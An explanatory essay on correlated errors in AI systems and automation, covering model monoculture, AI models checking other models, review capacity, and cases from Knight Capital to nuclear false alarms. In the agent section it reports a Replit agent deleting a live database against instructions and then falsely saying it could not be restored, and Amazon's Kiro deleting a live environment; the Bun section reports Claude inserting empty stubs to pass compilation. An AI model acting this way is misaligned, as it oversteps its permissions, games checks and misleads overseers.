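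A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. An organisation without an answer key would not know which model was best, so voting may still be better than choosing a model at random.

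Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation, in which someone works out a rough figure for a quantity they can't look up. On one set of questions, errors had a correlation of 0.59 between two different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. An employee who asks a chatbot the same question again and gets a similar answer has therefore learned very little about whether the answer is right. Larger models may behave differently.

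Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Agreement between employers is not always a mistake, however. If every employer ranked the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

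### Measuring whether models really differ

A company that buys a second model from another supplier could use Tieman and Markou's method to test whether the two models' answers are independent, without access to how the models work. Tieman and Markou collected up to 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a compression program. Such programs save space by storing a repeated pattern only once, so two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than two very different ones. The researchers then removed the part of this difference that came only from how often each character appeared.

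Pairs of models with more distinct patterns were less likely to fail together on ten tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their answers instead, agreement barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139, so two models can apparently express different opinions and still have the same weaknesses.

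The study compared existing models in pairs. It did not test whether a company that chose its models this way would make fewer mistakes. Even the pairs of models that differed most from each other failed together more often than chance would predict.

### Traders who read the same commentary

A trader's mistake, unlike a wrong answer on a test, moves the price that other traders see. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to trade a share in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, the price's recent trend and volatility, and analysts' opinions. After removing the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, they found that the remainders were more strongly correlated among more capable models. Unlike Kim's study, theirs detected no effect of sharing a provider, but with only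 seven models it could have missed a modest one.

A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, so about half of the variation was shared. This shared variation was not necessarily error, because a sensible trader might also respond to volatility or to an analyst's opinion. The link with capability is also less certain than it looks, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result.

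The researchers then simulated a market in one share whose true value began at 100, rose to 120 and fell to 90. They replaced some of the traders, who bought and sold at random, with AI traders that all used the same model in each run. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. Correlated behaviour helped here because the AI traders were right at the same time. When they also read ordinary, mixed commentary, the price still followed the true value more closely than it did with random traders alone.

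In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of AI traders' orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with ordinary comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

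A useful tool could plausibly become harmful in this way, but the experiment provides little evidence of how likely that is. The market had one asset, and the researchers ran each version with commentary only three times. They gave every trader the same misinformation and told them to act on it. Random traders are also an odd comparison, because they read nothing and so can't be misled. Human traders who believed the same eight comments would have sold too. A real market also has traders who profit by finding out that a popular story is false.

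### Whether the errors spread to people

Shared errors in AI models matter less if the people who consult them keep their own judgment. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective numbers, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

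That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Any two forecasters are scored against the same outcome, so a surprising one pushes both errors in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

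Spiro then examined 179 questions that had been open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, which explained the shift, and Spiro detected no separate influence from AI. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the three models were, and have less reason than most office workers to copy them.

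People and models may already share some mistakes. Across five subject areas, human forecasters before ChatGPT tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in much the same areas as models later did. Five areas is a very small sample, but models could plausibly have learned some mistakes from human writing. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that human errors are not independent either. Hiring managers in different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. An organisation that replaces 20 managers with one model therefore loses less diversity than it would if the managers' errors were independent.

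### How a more accurate tool can make decisions worse

Shared errors can do harm even when nothing goes visibly wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can both be worse off after adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own staff. They use "monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop.

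In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to everyone. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm has underrated the best candidate, both firms may pass over that person, whom a separate evaluator might have ranked higher.

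A small example shows how this can trap the firms. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Under one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of each firm's hire is as follows.

| Choice of method | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
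| Both use human evaluators | 2.241 |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 2.277 for that firm, 2.229 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. It gets 2.277 instead of 2.241 if the other uses a human evaluator, and 2.236 instead of 2.229 if the other uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with slightly worse employees than when both used human evaluators (2.236 instead of 2.241). Neither could discover this by comparing the algorithm's accuracy with its own evaluator's, because the algorithm is more accurate.

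The loss here is about 0.3%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4% and show that the loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than it gains. But if the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 90% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Under some other models of ranking errors, sharing does no harm.

Later work suggests that the danger is limited, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss from monoculture in one type of hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. Raghavan, who has become one of the main critics of the more pessimistic view, argues with Hedden that a shared algorithm need not leave more people unemployed, since firms still have the same number of jobs to fill. They add that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom everyone else's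 algorithm has missed. They are more concerned that a shared system will stop trying unfamiliar options and so never learn that it underrated them.

These arguments depend on competition for a fixed number of places. If every employer's software wrongly rejects one applicant, another applicant gets the job, but if every hospital's software misses the same disease, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

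### Mortgage ratings before 2008

The most expensive recent case of a shared error concerned mortgage securities and did not involve modern AI. In the years before 2008, American banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and sold them in layers. Investors in the safest layer lost money only if an unusually large share of the borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave many of these layers their highest rating, triple-A.

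The ratings depended heavily on how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose a security contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and its safest layer loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,200. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall sharply, in which case each loan has a 46% chance of default, compared with 6% otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the chance of a loss to the safest layer is now about 1 in 10.

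The agencies' models relied largely on data from years when house prices were rising, and they underestimated this risk. House prices then fell across the country. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Banks and pension funds had bought different securities to spread their risk, but the same mistake affected most of those securities. Rules that let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities had also given the ratings some regulatory force.

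The banks that sold the securities paid the rating agencies' fees, which gave the agencies a reason not to examine the securities too closely. Better models alone might therefore not have prevented the crisis. Still, a single optimistic assumption did far more damage than thousands of unrelated mistakes by individual investors could have.

### CrowdStrike and the advantage of a single repair

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike's customers ran very different businesses and had their own computer departments, but this did not protect them from a supplier's mistake that reached them all within minutes.

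One advantage of a shared fault is that the supplier may be able to correct it for every customer on the same day, whereas if 500 clerks misunderstand a rule, someone has to find and retrain all 500. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm can make faults such as discrimination easier to detect, because the results trace back to one ranking instead of many firms' separate decisions.

This advantage can fail, as it did for CrowdStrike. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff spent days repairing many of them by hand. An AI supplier could correct a model that had been misreading contracts, but the correction would not change the contracts that customers had already signed. The supplier would also have to learn about the fault first, which takes longer when the errors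 look plausible.

Releasing an update to a few customers first limits the damage from a fault if somebody watches the results. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for this kind of update after the failure. An organisation that uses AI could keep some of its work on an older model for a few weeks and investigate any differences between the two models' results.

CrowdStrike's automatic check let the faulty file through. The file required 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The checking program was also written for 21.

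### When one model checks another

Companies increasingly ask one AI model to check another's work because people can't review everything. As with layered human checks, the second model helps only with errors it does not share.

The best recent measurements are in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the second would miss 8% of the first one's mistakes, or 40 out of 500. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), or 300 out of 500.

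More capable models share more of their errors, but they make fewer. The errors of five smaller models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.20, but the models were wrong about a third of the time. Two of them would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for two of the leading models. A company would therefore be unwise to choose a poor checker just because it is different. Adding the five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the group's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

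Agreement among models can also make people too confident. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. Kohli estimated that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, while groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements, and the comparison somewhat favours people.

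A model that checks another may give higher marks to work that contains the mistakes it would make itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% right against 41%. Judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, including models from other families, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

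Using a different type of checker does not always prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for scoring, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors. The human raters may have followed conventions that nobody had explained to either type of model. If so, the remedy would be to write the conventions down.

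When two models lack the same information, consulting a third will not help if it lacks that information too. For example, if an agent writes a report on travel expenses without the March file, a model that receives only the report cannot tell that the file is missing, whichever company built the model.

An organisation can test a model that checks another model's work much as it would test a human reviewer, but with real mistakes that the first model has made. If the checker catches 40 out of 100, about 60% of similar errors will get through. The organisation could not have learned this from knowing that the checker is right 92% of the time.

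## Whether checking can keep up with volume and speed

Even an excellent reviewer can catch errors only in work they have time to read. If AI tools increase an office's output but not its hours for review, reviewers have to read a smaller share of the work or spend less time on each item.

Suppose four employees spend a total of 100 hours a week checking reports. The office produces 400 reports a week, so each report gets 15 minutes. Twenty of them (5%) contain a serious error, and a 15-minute review catches 80% of these, so four get through. Then the office adopts an AI tool and produces 2,000 reports a week with the same error rate. The reviewers could give every report three minutes, which might catch 30% of the errors. Or they could keep to 15 minutes and read only a fifth of the reports, chosen either at random or because they look riskiest. The last row of the table assumes that the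 fifth that looks riskiest contains half of the errors.

| | Share reviewed | Minutes each | Serious errors that get through each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 reports | 100% | 15 | 4 of 20 |
| 2,000 reports, all read quickly | 100% | 3 | 70 of 100 |
| 2,000 reports, a random fifth | 20% | 15 | 84 of 100 |
| 2,000 reports, the riskiest fifth | 20% | 15 | 60 of 100 |

A more accurate tool would help, but it could make a serious error in only about one report in 350 if the office wanted to keep three-minute reviews and get back to four errors a week. The office could instead hire 16 more reviewers. Reviewing the extra 1,600 reports properly takes 400 hours, while writing them would have taken 8,000 hours if each report used to take five. A shortage of review time therefore depends partly on how much an organisation chooses to spend on reviewers, except where few people are qualified to judge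 the work.

### Low-quality AI work between colleagues

When the sender of a document doesn't check it, the recipient has to. In September 2025, the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells coaching and training, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop". Coacci (2025) describes this as long-winded, low-value content that looks polished. In the previous month, 40% had received some, and each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* adds that 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% of it came from coworkers and 18% went from staff up to managers.

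BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures probably exaggerate the harm from AI. According to the accountancy magazine AB, each instance took recipients only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI, so they would have spent most of the two hours anyway. Counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce the $9 million to about $1.5 million, before subtracting any time the senders saved. The times are also employees' own estimates, and BetterUp has a commercial interest in workplace problems that training might solve.

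The survey also misses reports that were wrong but convincing, since it counts only work that the recipient recognised as poor.

McKinsey's *The state of AI* surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output. This figure is often misquoted as a share of firms. A similar share of respondents said that their organisations checked 20% or less. Those in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees reviewed everything. But respondents may not know what happens in other departments, and the survey is now more than two years old.

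In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether organisations had decided how and when AI outputs need human validation. Those that profited most from AI were more likely to have done so. They also found that 47% of midlevel managers and individual contributors had experienced at least one strain from using AI, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The strains they asked about included feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output. Executives who set review policies may therefore underestimate how much work those policies create for other people.

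### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Once its software went wrong, more reviewers would not have helped Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the firm mistakenly bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and lost more than $460 million as a result.

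Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code onto seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had turned this function on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders when it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares without testing whether the function still worked.

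Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, the old function turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, resulting in 4 million trades.

Senior staff saw at the opening that an account was filling up with unexpected shares, but their monitoring software did not display the firm's limits, could not stop an order, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

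Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it, and Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate those positions grew, enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the trading within a second. Knight also used the account for other purposes and might have needed a higher limit, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in about 80 seconds, with 3% of the eventual positions. Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 was far larger, but its algorithm sold slowly enough for the trader to cancel most of it.

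The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. That check would probably have taken a few minutes, and Knight began installing the code five days before it was due to go live. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

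### The crash of May 2010 and trading halts

Two years before Knight's failure, an automated sale may have helped cause a brief crash of the whole US stock market. On 6 May 2010 a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large companies' shares and worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%.

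An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and most shares had recovered about 15 minutes later. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as one cent. The cause remains disputed. Some researchers doubt that the large sale mattered so much, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that added to the selling pressure.

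Nobody can diagnose a market crash in five seconds, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return. A halt is therefore useful even when people are much too slow to review each trade, provided that something sensible happens during it.

In June 2010 regulators introduced five-minute halts for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced these with limits that block trades at prices too far from recent ones. The halts in force in 2012 did little to help Knight, because they did not apply during the first 15 minutes of trading and responded only to sharp price movements. A firm could buy shares it didn't want, at fairly ordinary prices, without triggering a halt. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to pay for nearly all of its mistaken trades.

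Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US markets had almost 1,300 of them, and investors struggled to value funds that held the halted shares.

### AI agents with access to live systems

AI agents can now act this quickly in ordinary companies. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the normal function for returning to an earlier version, and it worked.

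Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Lemkin's instruction had been a soft block, like the warnings that the Citigroup trader overrode, but separating the databases is a hard block that works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

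In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported a second case, in which engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a live system the previous December. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment the system ran in. Customers in one region of mainland China lost access for about 13 hours to a service that shows their spending. Amazon blamed user error rather than AI, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

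Amazon is probably right that an engineer with those permissions could have made the same mistake by hand. But a careful engineer might hesitate before deleting a live system, so permissions that are acceptable for that engineer may be too broad for an agent. Amazon responded partly by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. This is sensible for rare and dangerous actions, but if agents need such access hundreds of times a day, reviewers will run short of time, as they did in the office with 2,000 reports.

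Both companies recovered, and neither needed someone to have read the agent's command before it took effect. Lemkin could return to an earlier version, and the fault at Amazon affected only one service in one region. These protections do not require more reviewers as the number of actions grows. They have limits, though, because restoring a database does not recall an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

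### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers catch fewer errors per hour if they have become worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Examinations were then done with or without AI depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

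The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. The AI may not have helped at all, but a hospital that compared only the last two rates would have concluded that it did. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason. A company could make the same mistake if it measured an AI tool by switching it off for a day.

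The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and other things changed at the same time. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, called the work solid but noted that it was one study of one AI system.

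It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if AI had made them forget how to recognise an adenoma in that time. They may have paid less attention on days without it. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, three of the researchers behind the study said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

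A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the later patients were older and more often had symptoms. After adjustment for such differences, there was no clear lasting change in either direction.

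Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may disappear when people have to rely on themselves again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so a simple disagreement between rival groups is a less likely explanation. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a third study, also treats that study's results as reassuring, although Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with practice over the study's three years.

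Evidence of a permanent loss of skill is therefore weak, at least among people who learned their job before AI arrived. Neither colonoscopy study could show what happens to people who have never done the work without AI. Still, Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Even a temporary loss of attention would be enough to cause trouble in an organisation that expects staff to take over the moment a tool fails.

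### Automatic checks

The strongest reply to all this is that computers can check work too. In May 2026 a single engineer used AI to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another called Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude converted the 535,496 lines of Zig code in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it and makes Claude. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The Rust version is in regular use, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy of Claude Code.

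The change added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,500 hours to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on automatic checks. For each piece of code that one copy of Claude wrote, two other copies looked for mistakes. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. The Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, then found about 16,000 errors.

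Bun also had existing tests, which made more than a million checks that the program did what it should. They were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the initial rewriting at about two days, so most of the 11 days went on finding and correcting mistakes.

The checks themselves needed some supervision. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds. Before accepting the finished version, he also confirmed that the tests were running and that Claude had not skipped any.

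At least 19 new faults still got through, all of which the team has since corrected. One came from a line that checked a condition and also did some necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the developers' test version worked while the released one sometimes failed. The new Bun also fixed 128 bugs in the old one, so users probably ended up with fewer faults.

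Mathematics has an even stricter check, in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, and finished in 2014. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid argument however plausible it looks. AI models can now write proofs in this form, which removes much of the labour that made Hales's project long.

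A proof checker can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean, a widely used checker, defines any number divided by zero as zero. Someone who forgets this could prove a different statement from the one they had in mind. A person therefore has to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

### Work that has a test and work that does not

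Automatic checking works in these cases because the standard for a correct answer is independent of the AI's output. In other work, such a standard may exist for only part of the task.

| Kind of work | Possible automatic check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an existing program | Tests of the old program | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Mathematical proof | Proof checker | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
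| Bookkeeping | Comparison with bank balances | Whether a payment was justified |
| Report with references | Search for each source | Whether the source supports the claim and the argument is sound |
| New software | Tests written for the purpose | Whether the tests describe what users need |
| Hiring, strategy or policy advice | Checks of facts and arithmetic | Most of the recommendation |

Bun was an unusually favourable case because its developers had built up the tests over several years and the old program showed what the new one should do. A company that asks an AI agent for entirely new software has neither advantage. It can ask AI to write the tests too, but a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in the tests, and even models from different companies share some blind spots.

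The only test of a hiring or strategy decision may be its results. A company may need two years to find out that it entered the wrong market, and it will never see how the alternative would have turned out. AI can still help by finding contradictions or missing evidence in the recommendation, but no calculation can confirm that the choice is right.

Automatic checks that can clear only some of the work are still valuable because they leave people more time for the rest. If they could safely clear 1,500 of the office's 2,000 weekly reports, the four reviewers would have 12 minutes for each of the other 500, almost as long as before the AI tool arrived. If output doubled again with the same mix of work, they would have six minutes for each report they had to review.

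## Whether faulty outputs could lead to catastrophe

The largest losses described so far ran to billions of dollars, and most of the organisations responsible survived them. A catastrophe here means something much worse, such as a nuclear war or the collapse of institutions that a whole country depends on. Ordinary losses are a poor guide to events of that size.

Suppose a company's errors in a typical year include 1,000 that cost $1,000 each, 100 that cost $10,000 each, ten that cost $100,000 each and one that costs $1 million. If this pattern holds for larger errors, the company should expect a $10 million error once in ten years and a $1 billion error once in a thousand. But the company can't tell from one year's records whether it does. Payment limits might make any loss above $1 million impossible, or the company might be exposed to a disaster unrelated to its everyday mistakes.

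Errors that could have caused a catastrophe but didn't are more informative. False warnings of nuclear attack, none of which involved modern AI, are among the best documented, because governments investigated them and have since declassified many of the records.

### Two American false alarms

During the Cold War, NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, analysed data from warning satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and another was in the Pentagon. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, explain that the satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine while the radars tracked the missile itself. A fault or natural event that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one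 in the other. Some of these sensors also sent their data directly to the other three posts, so officers there could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing appeared on the live warning displays. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had seen no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies in less than a minute, and a conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

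The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

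Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) adds that NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers, because its data came by another route.

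Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based Soviet missile would have needed to arrive. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the timeline and finds no good reason for the delay. NORAD had told the other posts several times that it saw no attack, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a higher-level conference, which caused a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. New software meant to catch the error missed it. SAC sent its crews to the bombers again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other posts had dismissed the warning.

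Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop guarantees very little. The officers had checklists, but none covered a display that nobody trusted. This criticism is fair when applied to how long the alerts lasted, but less fair when applied to the decision to start the engines. Bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and the engines could easily be shut down again. Brown (1980) points out in *False Missile Alerts* that SAC often took the same step in training. The procedures let officers act on a doubtful warning as long as the action could be undone.

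Official views of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, said the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both could be right, since a crisis falls far short of a war. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained privately to Carter about the 1979 alarm. Sagan, the critic of redundancy, argues that a false alarm at a tenser moment might have ended worse.

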